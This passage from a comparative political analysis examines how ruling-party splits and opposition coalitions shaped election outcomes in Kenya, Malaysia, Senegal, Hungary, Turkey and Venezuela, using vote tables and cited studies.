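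The Carter Center's *Observing the 2002 Kenya Elections* points out that violence and fraud marred both elections. The official figures may therefore overstate Moi's support.

### The walkout from KANU

The constitution barred Moi from standing in 2002. In March of that year Raila Odinga, who had joined Moi's cabinet in 2001, merged his party into KANU and became its secretary-general. He hoped that Moi would choose him as successor, according to The Star's *How Narc under Kibaki lost the Rainbow dream* (2022). The merger brought Moi a former rival's voters, but it also added another ambitious politician to those hoping to succeed him.

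He chose Uhuru Kenyatta, the son of Kenya's first president. Kenyatta had lost his only parliamentary race in 1997 and entered parliament by appointment a year before his selection. *Election Watch* (2002), a National Democratic Institute newsletter, describes the revolt that followed. Odinga, Vice-President George Saitoti and two other contenders, Kalonzo Musyoka and Musalia Mudavadi, formed a faction called the Rainbow Alliance and demanded a secret ballot for the nomination. The director of elections had already announced that Kenyatta had the party's vote.

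Some dissidents had been preparing for longer than Moi knew. In Nation's *How opposition united to kill the ‘Moi project’*, a former KANU insider recalls approaching Odinga about a secret alliance of the party's politicians from western Kenya, only to find that Odinga had already gone much further than he had in loosening ties to Moi. Like most recollections by the winning side, this account may make the planning sound better than it was.

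Moi sacked Saitoti on 30 August and dismissed other dissidents from the cabinet. He presumably wanted to frighten the rest, but those he dismissed had less reason to stay in the party. On 9 September Moi told the party's national executive that there was no crisis, while police chased Rainbow supporters away from the building, as Africa Confidential's *Over the rainbow* (2002) reported. Odinga then led the dissidents out, and they regrouped as the Liberal Democratic Party, according to The Star's *How Raila's Kibaki Tosha decided 2002 elections* (2025).

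The defectors could join an existing alliance, the National Alliance Party of Kenya (NAK), which Kibaki, Wamalwa and Ngilu had formed before the walkout. In early September, NDI reported that the alliance had still not named a presidential candidate and was losing members. Njenga Karume, one of its main financiers, had switched his support to Kenyatta, saying that he wanted to be on the winning side. NAK settled on Kibaki later that month.

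On 14 October, KANU nominated Kenyatta. At an opposition rally in Nairobi the same day, Odinga told the crowd "Kibaki Tosha" ("Kibaki is enough"), which gave the joint opposition its candidate. NAK and the Liberal Democrats then formed the National Rainbow Coalition (NARC). *Kenya* (2003), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes it as a pact of 15 parties. The two sides agreed to share cabinet posts equally, and Odinga expected to become prime minister once a new constitution created the office.

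Kibaki won 62.2 percent of the vote in December and Kenyatta 31.3 percent. Simeon Nyachae, a former KANU minister who had refused to join the alliance, won 5.9 percent. NARC took 125 of the 210 elected seats in parliament, according to Ong's *Opposing Power*. For the first time, officials counted the ballots at polling stations instead of moving them to constituency centres, which made the totals harder to alter. Kenyatta conceded two days after the vote.

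### How much of Kibaki's victory came from the split

The 1997 results give a rough estimate of how Odinga's moves changed each side's support. If every voter had stayed with the same leader, his merger with KANU would have put the government ahead of NAK's three leaders, and his departure would have put it far behind.

| | KANU | Kibaki and his allies |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 votes, with Odinga in KANU | 51% | 47% |
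| 1997 votes, with Odinga in NARC | 40% | 58% |
| Actual result in 2002 | 31% | 62% |

Odinga's change of sides turns the opposition's 4-point deficit into an 18-point lead. KANU's further fall from 40 to 31 percent could have several causes, including the other defectors and Kenyatta's inexperience. Baturo adds that Moi and other insiders had less reason to spend heavily on the campaign because Moi was not running.

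A poll from before the walkout also suggests that the split mattered. NDI reported that KANU won seven of ten hypothetical contests, and that Kibaki and Wamalwa won only against lesser-known KANU candidates. But in almost every contest, the votes for Nyachae and the NAK candidate together exceeded KANU's, so an alliance that included Nyachae might have beaten an undivided KANU. Nyachae would not join, and without him the opposition would probably have lost.

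The final margin was so large that Kibaki and Odinga might not have needed each other. If they had run separately and divided NARC's 62 percent between them, the stronger would have finished ahead of Kenyatta unless the split was almost exactly even, though he might still have needed a runoff to satisfy the provincial rule. But their combined vote might have been smaller without the alliance. Local politicians and donors who joined NARC because it looked likely to win might have stayed with KANU if its opponents had split again, as they had in 1992 and 1997. Karume's move to Kenyatta in August shows that the government could attract money too.

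Howard and Roessler stress opposition leaders' decision to form a coalition, while those who disagree point to the quarrel over Moi's successor. Odinga's departure from KANU fits both accounts, because it split the ruling party and allied him with three other candidates from 1997, Kibaki, Wamalwa and Ngilu. He had run against Moi that year before joining Moi's government, and his party had merged with KANU only about seven months before he left. A dataset with separate columns for elite defection and opposition unity would record his decision twice.

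### Malaysia's scandal and an unlikely reconciliation

Malaysia's ruling party split while its leader was still in office and wanted to stay. The United Malays National Organisation (UMNO) had led every government since independence in 1957, most recently as head of the Barisan Nasional coalition. It had handled an earlier succession without much trouble. Mahathir retired in 2003 after 22 years as prime minister, and the coalition won 198 of 219 seats the next year under his chosen successor.

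The later crisis concerned 1MDB, a state investment fund whose advisory board Prime Minister Najib Razak chaired. In July 2015, journalists reported that nearly $700 million had reached his personal bank accounts. He denied wrongdoing and said the money was a Saudi donation. Within weeks he removed the attorney-general. He also dismissed his deputy prime minister, Muhyiddin Yassin, who had questioned his handling of the affair, and dropped another critic, Shafie Apdal, from the cabinet. In 2016 the US Justice Department alleged that officials of the fund and their associates had misappropriated more than $3.5 billion.

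Mahathir had been calling for Najib to resign and left UMNO in February 2016. His son had lost his post as chief minister of the state of Kedah earlier that month, so family interest may have mattered as well as the scandal. Mahathir and Muhyiddin then founded the party Bersatu, and Shafie founded another, Warisan, in his home state of Sabah. Malaysia's economy was growing steadily, by almost 6 percent in 2017, so a national recession cannot explain these departures. A corruption scandal can evidently give defectors the kind of issue that a shrinking economy gives them in Reuter and Gandhi's account.

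Bersatu needed the parties that Mahathir had spent his career fighting, and above all the supporters of Anwar Ibrahim. Mahathir had dismissed Anwar in 1998, and his government then prosecuted and jailed Anwar for corruption and sodomy, charges Anwar called political. Anwar was in prison again on a later sodomy conviction when Mahathir came to see him at a Kuala Lumpur court in September 2016, their first meeting in 18 years.

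When their alliance, Pakatan Harapan, named Mahathir as its choice for prime minister in January 2018, it also agreed that his deputy would be Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah Wan Ismail, who led Anwar's party, PKR. The new government would seek a royal pardon for Anwar, who would then succeed Mahathir. This order of succession was easier to agree on because Anwar could not stand for election from prison and needed Mahathir to win before he could compete for the job.

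Anwar also had some protection against a broken promise. A Malaysian prime minister needs a majority in parliament, so Mahathir would depend on PKR's members for as long as he governed. Odinga had no similar leverage over Kibaki, because voters elected the Kenyan president directly and parliament could not easily replace him. But the Malaysian agreement did not set a date for the handover, which left the timing open to dispute.

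### A victory without the Islamists

In May 2018, Pakatan Harapan won about 46 percent of the vote and 113 of the 222 seats. Its ally Warisan won another eight. Barisan Nasional fell to 34 percent and 79 seats, and PAS, the Islamist party, won 17 percent and 18 seats.

PAS had belonged to the previous opposition alliance, which broke up in 2015 after the party quarrelled with the secular Democratic Action Party (DAP) over Islamic criminal law. Some PAS moderates founded Amanah and joined Pakatan Harapan, but PAS ran against both main coalitions in most of peninsular Malaysia. Under Donno's definition, which required every major opposition party to unite, 2018 would count as a victory for a divided opposition.

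Fuller opposition unity does not always produce a better result, as the comparison with 2013 shows. That year PAS, the DAP and PKR fought the election together and won 51 percent of the vote but only 89 seats. Five years later a narrower alliance won with fewer votes. The electoral map explains some of this. UMNO was strongest in rural Malay constituencies, many of which had far fewer voters than the urban ones where the opposition won large majorities. In 2018 the government's national vote share fell by almost 14 points, and the opposition could win seats that it could not have won before.

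Bersatu won only 13 of Pakatan Harapan's 113 seats. Without those 13, the alliance and Warisan would have had 108 seats, four short of a majority, although another opposition party might have won some of them. Mahathir may also have helped candidates from other parties by reassuring Malay voters about the DAP. His effect cannot be separated from that of anger over 1MDB or the cost of living using national totals, because he made those complaints the centre of his campaign.

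### Splits that did not defeat the government

If a split in the ruling party were enough by itself, Kenya's and Malaysia's governments should have lost much earlier.

| Election | Recent split in the ruling party | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia 1990 | UMNO faction founds Semangat '46 | Two linked alliances | Government wins 127 of 180 seats |
| Kenya 1992 | Kibaki and others leave KANU | Three strong candidates | Moi wins with 36% |
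| Malaysia 1999 | Mahathir dismisses Anwar | Main parties allied, including PAS | Government wins 148 of 193 seats |
| Zambia 2001 | Two former vice-presidents run separately | Many candidates | Government wins with 29% |
| Kenya 2002 | Odinga leads a walkout | Nearly all united behind Kibaki | Opposition wins with 62% |
| Malaysia 2013 | No comparable split | Main parties allied, including PAS | Government wins with 47% |
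| Malaysia 2018 | Mahathir and others leave UMNO | Allied without PAS | Opposition wins 113 of 222 seats |

Kenya in 1992 and Zambia in 2001 are good evidence that opposition unity matters after a ruling party splits. Both governments lost senior members and most of the vote, but survived because their opponents ran against one another. In Malaysia in 2013, by contrast, a united opposition won a majority of votes but could not overcome the electoral map without a split in UMNO.

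Malaysia's 1990 and 1999 elections are harder to explain with either argument. The ruling party had split and its opponents were cooperating, yet the government won more than half the vote both times. Voters were fairly satisfied with the economy in 1990, and the recovery from the Asian financial crisis had begun by 1999. A prominent defector is not enough to defeat a government that most voters still prefer. These seven elections also come from only three countries, and either factor might appear more important in a different selection.

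On this evidence, the split probably contributed more than opposition organisation to the size of Kibaki's victory. The Malaysian result was much closer, so almost anything that moved a few seats could have decided it, including the years the DAP and PKR had spent building support before Mahathir joined them. In both countries, the opposition parties also determined whether defectors had a useful alliance to join. Makoni won 8 percent of the vote in Zimbabwe without such an alliance, and it was of little use to anyone.

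### What the former rulers cost

Coalitions reward defectors partly with offices. Pakatan Harapan gave Bersatu 52 of the 165 constituencies in peninsular Malaysia to contest, one more than PKR and many more than the DAP, although the new party had never fought a general election. Bersatu won only a quarter of them, but its leader became prime minister, at the age of 92, with far fewer members of parliament than either PKR or the DAP. Those parties accepted this because they thought Bersatu could reach Malay voters whom they could not.

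The parties' supporters also had to accept people who had harmed them. In 1987 Mahathir's government had detained more than 100 people without trial, including the DAP leader Lim Kit Siang, who campaigned beside Mahathir three decades later. In Kenya, Kibaki promised to fight corruption, but his allies included ministers who had served Moi for years. Saitoti had been finance minister during the Goldenberg affair, in which the treasury paid huge sums for largely fictitious exports of gold and diamonds. A public inquiry later recommended charging him, but a court blocked the prosecution.

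An opposition that promises to punish everyone who served the government gives insiders a good reason to stay loyal. Promising to punish nobody may win more defectors but disappoint voters who want justice. Koštunica made a similar choice in Serbia when he told officials he would not take revenge. A coalition could limit the promise to people who defect before the election, which would reward them for taking a risk, but the most valuable defectors are often senior enough to be responsible for the worst abuses.

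Former insiders may also be less reliable partners after the victory. They are used to governing with a compliant judiciary and a partisan civil service, and may see little reason to reform either. They can often return to their old allies more easily than a lifelong opponent of the government could. Bersatu's supporters held views close to UMNO's on Malay privileges, so a new coalition with UMNO would hurt Bersatu less than it would hurt the DAP. Both NARC and Pakatan Harapan broke apart in office, each after a dispute over promises to a partner.

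A defector can avoid some of these bargains by building his own party, as Péter Magyar did in Hungary after breaking with Fidesz. He then has no partners to compensate, but the old opposition parties must give up their voters to him.

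## Senegal 2000, 2012 and 2024: three defeats of a government by different routes

Senegal's voters have removed a government three times since independence in 1960. In 2000 and 2012, politicians who had left the ruling party were central to the opposition's victory, as in Kenya and Malaysia. In 2024 the winner was Bassirou Diomaye Faye, a former tax official who was released from prison ten days before the vote.

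In all of Senegal's presidential elections since 2000, a candidate has needed more than half the vote to avoid a runoff between the top two. Many of the same politicians also took part in more than one election. Abdoulaye Wade was the challenger in 2000 and the incumbent in 2012, and Moustapha Niasse ran against the government in both years. Comparing these elections can show how the same electoral rule worked when opposition parties behaved differently, but it cannot isolate the effect of unity, because the economy, the parties and the courts also changed over 24 years.

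| Election | Government's candidate, first round | Leading challenger, first round | Runoff | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Diouf 41.3% | Wade 31.0% | Wade 58.5% | Opposition |
| 2007 | Wade 55.9% | Seck 14.9% | None | Government |
| 2012 | Wade 34.8% | Sall 26.6% | Sall 65.8% | Opposition |
| 2019 | Sall 58.3% | Seck 20.5% | None | Government |
| 2024 | Ba 35.8% | Faye 54.3% | None | Opposition |

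The government faced several opponents in every first round, and it won only when its candidate officially passed 50 percent in that round. On these figures, uniting all opposition voters behind one candidate would not have changed which side won any of the five elections. A joint campaign might still have raised turnout or attracted government supporters, but vote totals cannot show this.

### 2000: a former minister's voters

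The Socialist Party had governed for forty years when President Abdou Diouf sought re-election in 2000. In 1993 he had beaten Abdoulaye Wade by 58 percent to 32 in the first round. In 2000 Wade's share was slightly lower, but Diouf's fell by 17 points, which forced a runoff. Moustapha Niasse, who had twice been Diouf's foreign minister before leaving the Socialists, took 16.8 percent.

Niasse backed Wade in the second round, held three weeks after the first. Diouf received about 3,000 fewer votes than in the first round, while Wade's total rose from 518,740 to 969,332. The six eliminated candidates had won 463,327 votes between them, slightly more than Wade gained.

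Wade won the runoff by 281,363 votes, and Niasse had won 280,538 in the first round. If all of Niasse's voters then backed Wade, they supplied almost his entire lead, and Diouf would have won easily had they backed him instead. But they had already voted against Diouf once, so many might have chosen Wade without Niasse's endorsement.

The runoff also made the bargain easier. Niasse no longer had a candidacy to give up, so he risked much less by trusting Wade than he would have by withdrawing before the first round. Wade made him prime minister in April 2000, but Niasse held the post for only eleven months.

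### 2012: agreement on who should leave

According to Kelly's *Senegal* (2012), Wade kept many of the methods he had condemned in opposition. He filled the Constitutional Court with allies and gave salaries and diplomatic passports to politicians who joined his coalition. The number of parties tripled to 174 by 2010. A politician who quarrelled with Wade could leave his party, start another and stay in his coalition on better terms, which made opposition alliances weak and unstable.

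The opposition nevertheless had some practice working together. After boycotting the 2007 parliamentary election, parties joined with unions and civic groups in a national conference that held public consultations in every administrative department. Several participants then formed an alliance, Benno Siggil Senegaal (United to Boost Senegal), which won most of the major cities in the 2009 local elections. In Dakar, the capital, it defeated the president's son Karim.

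Wade had said in 2007 that the constitution barred him from a third term, but he later changed his mind. The 2001 constitution set a five-year term, renewable once. It let the sitting president complete the seven-year term he had won in 2000, but applied its other provisions to him. Wade's supporters argued that his first term therefore did not count towards the limit. Kelly reports that most independent constitutional experts disagreed, because the two-term rule was one of the provisions that applied to him.

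In June 2011 he also proposed letting a candidate win in the first round with 25 percent of the vote. On 23 June, protesters surrounded the National Assembly, and the amendment failed although Wade's allies had a majority. The June 23 Movement (M23), named after the protest, brought together more than fifty parties and civic groups. Y'en a Marre ("Fed Up"), a movement founded by young rappers, joined the demonstrations against his candidacy. In January 2012 the Constitutional Court nevertheless allowed Wade to run. At least ten people died in protests and police violence during the dispute.

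M23's members agreed that Wade should leave office, but not on who should replace him. Niasse ran for Benno Siggil Senegaal and won 13.2 percent, while Ousmane Tanor Dieng ran for the Socialists and won 11.3 percent. Together they had about 56,000 fewer votes than Macky Sall, who came second. A joint candidate might have attracted enough extra support to overtake Sall, so the split may have decided which opposition politician became president, though Wade still lost.

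Sall had been Wade's prime minister and directed his 2007 campaign. He lost the presidency of the National Assembly after asking it to examine Karim Wade's activities, then founded his own party. He took part in M23 only briefly and had spent much of the previous two years building his party around the country. The three candidates who consistently attended M23's protests won less than 12 percent combined. The movement evidently did more to make Wade's candidacy an issue than to help the politicians who marched with it.

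The opposition then united behind Sall for the runoff. He promised to restore the five-year presidential term, which Wade had lengthened, and to enforce the two-term limit. Sall's total rose by nearly 1.2 million votes, more than the 1.05 million that the twelve eliminated candidates had won, while Wade gained only 50,000. *Senegal's Fragile Democracy* (Tejan-Cole, 2012) recounts that Wade telephoned Sall to concede after officials had counted only about 15 percent of the ballots. Kelly mentions rumours that military officers had pressed Wade to accept defeat. Niasse became president of the National Assembly and held the post for ten years, a much greater reward than Wade had given him.

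Wade's 34.8 percent would have won the election outright under the rule he had proposed. But opposition leaders might have tried harder to unite if they had not expected a runoff.

Voters may also have needed little guidance from party leaders. *Visibility of autocratization and election outcomes* (Hern 2025) covers 98 competitive African elections and links visible abuses to government defeat, as Hern and Jacob did in their wider sample. A disputed third term is a highly visible abuse. If it turned people against Wade, most of the eliminated candidates' supporters would probably have voted for whoever faced him.

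### 2024: keeping the election on the calendar

Ousmane Sonko, leader of the Pastef party, came third in the 2019 presidential election with 15.7 percent of the vote and became President Sall's most prominent opponent. His prosecution set off deadly protests in 2021 and 2023. Sall announced in July 2023 that he would not seek a third term, but his government dissolved Pastef later that month. In January 2024 the Supreme Court upheld Sonko's conviction for defaming a minister, and the Constitutional Council rejected his candidacy.

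According to the European Union election observers' *Rapport final* (MOE UE, 2024), Sonko had prepared for this by choosing three possible stand-ins: Bassirou Diomaye Faye, Habib Sy and Cheikh Tidiane Dièye. Faye, Pastef's secretary-general, had been in prison since April 2023, but no court had convicted him, so he could still run. All three got onto the ballot. Sy and Dièye used their campaigns to promote Sonko's programme, then announced their withdrawal in Faye's favour near the end of the campaign, too late for their names to be removed.

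On 3 February, hours before the campaign was due to begin, Sall postponed the election. He cited a dispute over the selection of candidates, including corruption allegations against constitutional judges. Two days later, after gendarmes had removed opposition deputies from the chamber, the National Assembly moved the vote to December. The ruling coalition had 82 of the 165 seats and needed 99 votes. It got the rest from Wade's old party, the PDS, according to the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. The Council had excluded the party's candidate, Karim Wade, because he held French nationality when he applied, and a delay might have let him run.

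Sixteen of the nineteen remaining candidates formed a front against the postponement. Two of them belonged to the ruling coalition but were running against its official candidate, Amadou Ba. Civic groups organised protests, during which four people died. On 15 February, the Council struck down both the new law and Sall's decree. According to Africa in Harlem, 47 deputies and seven candidates had brought the case.

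Sall still did not set a date. He called a national dialogue, which all but two of the candidates boycotted, and it proposed 2 June, two months after his term was due to end. Fifteen candidates went back to the Council. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 5/E/2024* (2024) required the vote to take place before his term expired on 2 April and set it for 31 March. The government chose 24 March instead, and the Council accepted.

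Few people had expected the Council to defy the president. *Why Senegal's Democracy Survived* (2025) credits judicial independence and the persistence of civic groups. Soma (2024), in *Insurrection juridictionnelle au Sénégal*, is much more critical, arguing that the judges abandoned their own precedents under popular pressure. Pressure alone does not explain the decision, since protests had not stopped the Council from approving Wade's candidacy in 2012. The judges may also have wanted to defend themselves, because Sall had used allegations against them to justify the delay.

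### A coalition or a single movement?

Faye left prison on 14 March under an amnesty and won the election ten days later with 54.3 percent of the vote. Ba took 35.8 percent, and no other candidate reached 3 percent. Faye was the first candidate other than a sitting president to win in the first round, according to IDOS (2024), a German research institute.

The endorsements Faye received give some grounds for calling his win a coalition victory, but they probably did not decide who became president. The PDS endorsed him on 15 March, as did a former prime minister, Aminata Touré. He finished about 192,000 votes above the halfway mark, so their support may have spared him a runoff, but he would have entered any runoff far ahead of Ba.

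In 2022 Pastef had belonged to a real coalition, which won 56 seats in parliament. By 2024 one of its partners, the former Dakar mayor Khalifa Sall, was running against Faye, and won only 1.6 percent. Sy and Dièye were Sonko's own choices, so their withdrawal was not a concession by rival parties. With the slogan "Diomaye is Ousmane", Faye asked people to vote for Sonko's movement under another name. In November 2024 Pastef won 130 of the 165 seats in parliament (Noyes and Sall, *Senegal's Remarkable Win for Democracy*, 2024), although by then it had the advantage of being in government.

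The election is better described as one that a broad alliance rescued and a single movement won. The sixteen candidates had to agree only that the vote should happen on time, and none had to withdraw. Voters then largely united the opposition by abandoning the smaller candidates.

### Was Senegal authoritarian?

These victories are evidence about authoritarian elections only if the defeated governments were authoritarian, and scholars disagree about that. Kelly calls Wade's regime competitive authoritarian, but *Continuity and Change in Senegalese Party Politics* describes the 2012 elections as confirming Senegal's reputation as one of Africa's most stable democracies. Some indices also rated the country a democracy in some of these years.

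Kelly thinks analysts gave too much weight to the change of president in 2000 and too little to how Wade governed afterwards. Przeworski's scheme does the same, because it dates democracy from an electoral defeat. *Senegal's Elections* (Melly 2012) is a useful check because it was written before the result was known. In the subtitle, Melly asks whether the country was heading "towards dictatorship or consolidating democracy".

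The evidence from 2024 is similarly mixed. Sall's government had dissolved the main opposition party, jailed hundreds of its activists and cut off mobile internet access. But judges enforced the limit on his term, and European Union observers found the voting and counting orderly and transparent. Senegal seems to have been competitive authoritarian in the months before each crisis was resolved, but it was a mild case. The opposition could split among several candidates in the first round because it could expect a reasonably honest count and, if necessary, a second round.

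Wade's victory in 2000 and Sall's in 2012 are evidence for coalitions only if runoff endorsements count as coalitions. A researcher who considers Senegal a democracy would leave out all three elections.

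## United oppositions that lost or were denied power: Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela

Opposition parties in Hungary and Turkey united, as researchers and foreign donors had long advised, but lost. Six Hungarian parties ran a joint list for parliament in 2022, and six Turkish parties backed a joint candidate for president in 2023. A single opposition party later beat each government, in Turkey's local elections of 2024 and Hungary's parliamentary election of 2026. Venezuela's opposition united behind one candidate in 2024. Its copies of the polling-station results show that he won by more than two to one, but the government declared victory.

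*Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone* (Şar and Musil, 2026) concludes from Hungary and Turkey that uniting voters behind one credible party works better than building the broadest possible alliance.

| Election | How the opposition ran | Main challenger | Government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary 2022, parliament | Six parties on one list | 34.4% | 54.1% | Government stays |
| Turkey 2023, presidential runoff | Six parties behind one candidate | 47.8% | 52.2% | Government stays |
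| Turkey 2024, local | Largest party mostly alone | 37.8% | 35.5% | Opposition wins most big cities |
| Venezuela 2024, official figures | Alliance behind one candidate | 43% | 52% | Government stays |
| Venezuela 2024, opposition's tally sheets | The same alliance | 67% | 30% | Government stays |
| Hungary 2026, parliament | New party alone | 53.2% | 38.6% | Opposition takes office |

### Hungary's joint list

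Hungary elects 106 members of parliament by plurality in single-member districts and 93 from national lists. In 2018, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 49 percent of the list vote and 91 of the 106 districts. The six parties that later allied together won 46 percent of the list vote. They tried cooperating in the 2019 local elections, and their joint candidate for mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, beat the incumbent by 51 percent to 44.

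The six were the Democratic Coalition (DK), the Socialists, the formerly far-right Jobbik, the liberal Momentum, and two green parties, Dialogue and LMP. In December 2020 they agreed to run a single list. The government contributed to this decision in 2020 by raising to 71 the number of districts a party must contest before it can register a national list. This rule can force parties into tactical coalitions, according to the Council of Europe observers' report, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026).

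More than 850,000 people voted in the primary the alliance held in September and October 2021 to choose its leader and district candidates. Klára Dobrev of DK won the first round of the contest for the prime ministerial nomination, ahead of Karácsony and Péter Márki-Zay, the conservative mayor of a provincial town. The two mayors agreed that one of them should withdraw to stop Dobrev, but could not agree which. Karácsony withdrew two days before the second round, which Márki-Zay won by 57 percent to 43.

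Márki-Zay resembled Vojislav Koštunica, who had beaten Milošević in Serbia, in two ways. He was a conservative whom Orbán could not easily dismiss as a left-winger, and he had no large party that could dominate its partners. But he had no organisation of his own to run a national campaign, and the parties whose candidates he had just defeated controlled most of the staff and money.

In April 2022, the alliance won 34.4 percent of the list vote, 12 points less than its members had won separately in 2018. Fidesz won 54.1 percent and 135 of the 199 seats. Joint candidates took 19 districts, up from the 15 that Fidesz's divided opponents had won that year. Cooperation apparently prevented some vote-splitting, but the alliance had lost too many voters for this to matter much.

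Şar and Musil give three reasons for the defeat: public infighting, ideological compromises that drove voters to fringe parties, and a failure to look capable of governing. As evidence for the second, they say that many of Jobbik's rural voters left for Our Homeland, a far-right party that had split from Jobbik. But Our Homeland won only 5.9 percent of the vote, so even if all its voters had come from the alliance, they would account for only half the alliance's losses. With those votes added back, the alliance would still have been 14 points behind Fidesz, whose own share rose by almost 5 points.

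They also argue that these failures kept many opposition supporters from voting. But turnout was just under 70 percent, almost the same as in 2018. If many opposition supporters stayed home, roughly as many other people must have started voting.

Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks before the election. Márki-Zay suggested that Hungary could send military support to Ukraine, and Orbán used the remark to claim that the opposition would drag the country into the war. The government could repeat this claim almost without limit. *Hungary Parliamentary Elections and Referendum 3 April 2022* (2022), by ODIHR, Europe's main election-observation body, found that biased news coverage and government advertising gave Fidesz a pervasive campaign platform. It is hard to say how many votes the alliance lost because of the war, since the polls were unreliable. Polls from the last two weeks of the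 campaign put the alliance at between 40 and 47 percent, and all of them overestimated its support.

### A single party in 2026

The alliance broke up soon after its defeat. Hungary then had some of the highest inflation in the European Union, but the old opposition parties did not benefit. DK, the largest, never got above 20 percent in the polls.

In February 2024, journalists revealed that the president had pardoned a man convicted of covering up child sexual abuse at a children's home. Péter Magyar, a former diplomat and state-company director, publicly broke with Fidesz. His ex-wife had countersigned the pardon as justice minister. That spring he took over a tiny party called Tisza, which won almost 30 percent in the European election in June. The joint list of DK, the Socialists and Dialogue won 8 percent.

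Magyar refused to ally with the existing opposition parties, which he accused of complicity in Fidesz's rule, and Ishikawa adds that he did not recruit former Fidesz politicians either. This made Orbán's usual attacks less effective. For years Orbán had warned voters about Ferenc Gyurcsány, an unpopular former prime minister who led DK. DK belonged to the opposition alliance in 2022, but in 2026 Magyar was attacking DK himself. Attacking Magyar personally risked reminding people that Fidesz had appointed him to public posts.

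Magyar also campaigned where the old opposition had been weak. *Breaking the Spell*, a report by the democracy group D-Hub written a hundred days after the election, says he visited more than 700 towns and villages. More than 2,500 local groups, called Tisza Islands, organised supporters between his visits. By 2025, according to the report, more Hungarians expected a Tisza win than a Fidesz win. This gave other opposition parties a reason to leave the race.

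Most of these parties stood aside. Momentum and Márki-Zay's new party decided in June 2025 not to run. LMP and two smaller parties, the Solution Movement and the Second Reform Era Party, followed in January 2026, and Dialogue and the Socialists in February. Momentum and LMP said they wanted to help change the government, but some parties also had practical reasons. The Socialists lacked candidates and volunteers, and the Second Reform Era Party was short of money. Of the six parties in the 2022 alliance, four stood aside and a fifth, Jobbik, did not register a national list. Only DK registered one, and it fell below the 5 percent threshold for seats.

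According to the official final results reported by Hispán, Tisza won 53.2 percent of the list vote and 141 seats, including 96 of the 106 districts. Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 38.6 percent and 52 seats, and Our Homeland won 5.6 percent and the remaining six. Some accounts give Tisza 55.3 percent, which is its share of the district vote. Tisza had eight seats more than the two-thirds it needed to change the constitution. The electoral system that had magnified Fidesz's victories also magnified Tisza's, giving it 71 percent of the seats. Geo News (2026) reported that Orbán called the result "painful for us, but clear" on election night.

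Tisza would probably have won even without the withdrawals. If the absent parties had run and taken 5 points from it, Tisza would still have led by about 48 percent to 39, but it might have lost enough close districts to miss the two-thirds majority.

### Turkey's Table of Six

Turkey's alliance, which journalists called the Table of Six, was as varied as Hungary's. It consisted of the secular Republican People's Party (CHP), the nationalist Good Party, the Islamist Felicity Party, the small Democrat Party, and two parties founded by former colleagues of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In February 2022 its leaders published a plan to replace Erdoğan's powerful presidency with a parliamentary system. The change would also have reduced each partner's fear of what the others might do with the office.

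The six leaders put off choosing a candidate for another year. In early March 2023, ten weeks before the election, five of them settled on the CHP's leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. Meral Akşener, the leader of the Good Party, walked out because she thought he would lose. She wanted one of two CHP mayors, Ekrem İmamoğlu of Istanbul or Mansur Yavaş of Ankara. She returned three days later, after her partners promised to make both mayors vice-presidents. The five party leaders other than Kılıçdaroğlu were also to be vice-presidents. The alliance produced a policy document with some 2,000 goals but, as Şar and Musil point out, never turned it into a message that voters could easily follow.

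Kılıçdaroğlu won 44.9 percent in the first round to Erdoğan's 49.5. Sinan Oğan, an ultranationalist, took 5.2 percent and then endorsed Erdoğan, who won the runoff by 52.2 to 47.8. Şar and Musil argue that the alliance lost nationalist voters by seeking the support of the main pro-Kurdish party. This argument is more plausible than their similar one about Hungary, because Kılıçdaroğlu and Oğan together had just over half of the first-round vote. But Kurdish voters were a large part of Kılıçdaroğlu's support, so an alliance that rejected them could easily have lost more than it gained.

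The partners also made large concessions to some of their allies. The CHP gave the four smallest parties places on its own parliamentary lists, and their politicians won nearly 40 of its 169 seats. Conservatives hesitated to vote for a CHP list, and some CHP supporters did not want to elect conservatives. The two parties led by Erdoğan's former colleagues brought experience of government but few votes, unlike the defectors who joined Kibaki in Kenya.

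### What the CHP won alone

After the defeat, the CHP replaced Kılıçdaroğlu with Özgür Özel and tried to renew its pact with the Good Party for the local elections of March 2024. The Good Party refused, and almost every opposition party ran its own candidates. The CHP coordinated with the pro-Kurdish party in only a few cities. Nationally, the CHP won 37.8 percent of the vote to 35.5 percent for Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP). It took the mayor's office in 35 of Turkey's 81 provincial capitals and metropolitan areas, up from 21 in 2019.

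Şar and Musil think the failed negotiations helped the CHP. With so many small parties running, opposition voters could see that only the CHP had a realistic chance, so they deserted the others. The CHP could appeal to all of them as a "Türkiye Alliance" without sharing candidacies or negotiating a programme. It could also point to its record in Istanbul and Ankara, and Erdoğan could no longer exploit its dealings with the pro-Kurdish party as much.

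However, comparing the 2023 presidential election with the 2024 local elections exaggerates the advantage of running alone. A Turkish mayor can win with a plurality, but a president needs more than half the vote. The CHP won the local elections with 37.8 percent, 10 points less than Kılıçdaroğlu's share in the presidential runoff he lost. A presidential candidate with 37.8 percent would have needed the supporters of several other parties to win.

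The 2019 local elections are a fairer comparison with 2024, and an opposition alliance won Istanbul and Ankara that year too. Running alone in 2024, the CHP won more provinces than in 2019. Yavaş's share of the vote in Ankara rose from 51 to 60 percent, while İmamoğlu's in Istanbul fell from 54 percent in the 2019 rerun to 51 percent. Running alone seems to have worked at least as well as an alliance in local elections, but these results do not show that alliances lose and single parties win.

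The government's supporters were also divided in 2024. The Islamist New Welfare Party, which had backed Erdoğan in 2023, ran its own candidates and won 6 percent of the vote. Together, it and the AKP won more votes than the CHP. Turnout fell from 87 percent in the first round of the presidential election to 78 percent. Inflation was close to 70 percent a year, and the central bank had raised its interest rate to 50 percent, so many pensioners and conservative workers had reason to stay at home or protest. A united opposition might also have benefited from these conditions.

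Since then, the government has removed 22 CHP mayors from office and jailed İmamoğlu. There has not yet been a national election to test the CHP's new strength.

### Venezuela: winning the vote and losing the count

Venezuela's opposition, like Hungary's, chose its leader in a primary. It organised the vote without the state's electoral council, and about 2.4 million people took part in October 2023. María Corina Machado, who had long criticised other opposition leaders for being too ready to negotiate with President Nicolás Maduro, won more than 92 percent of the vote after two prominent rivals withdrew. The result made her right to lead much harder to dispute than that of Márki-Zay, who had come third in the first round of Hungary's primary.

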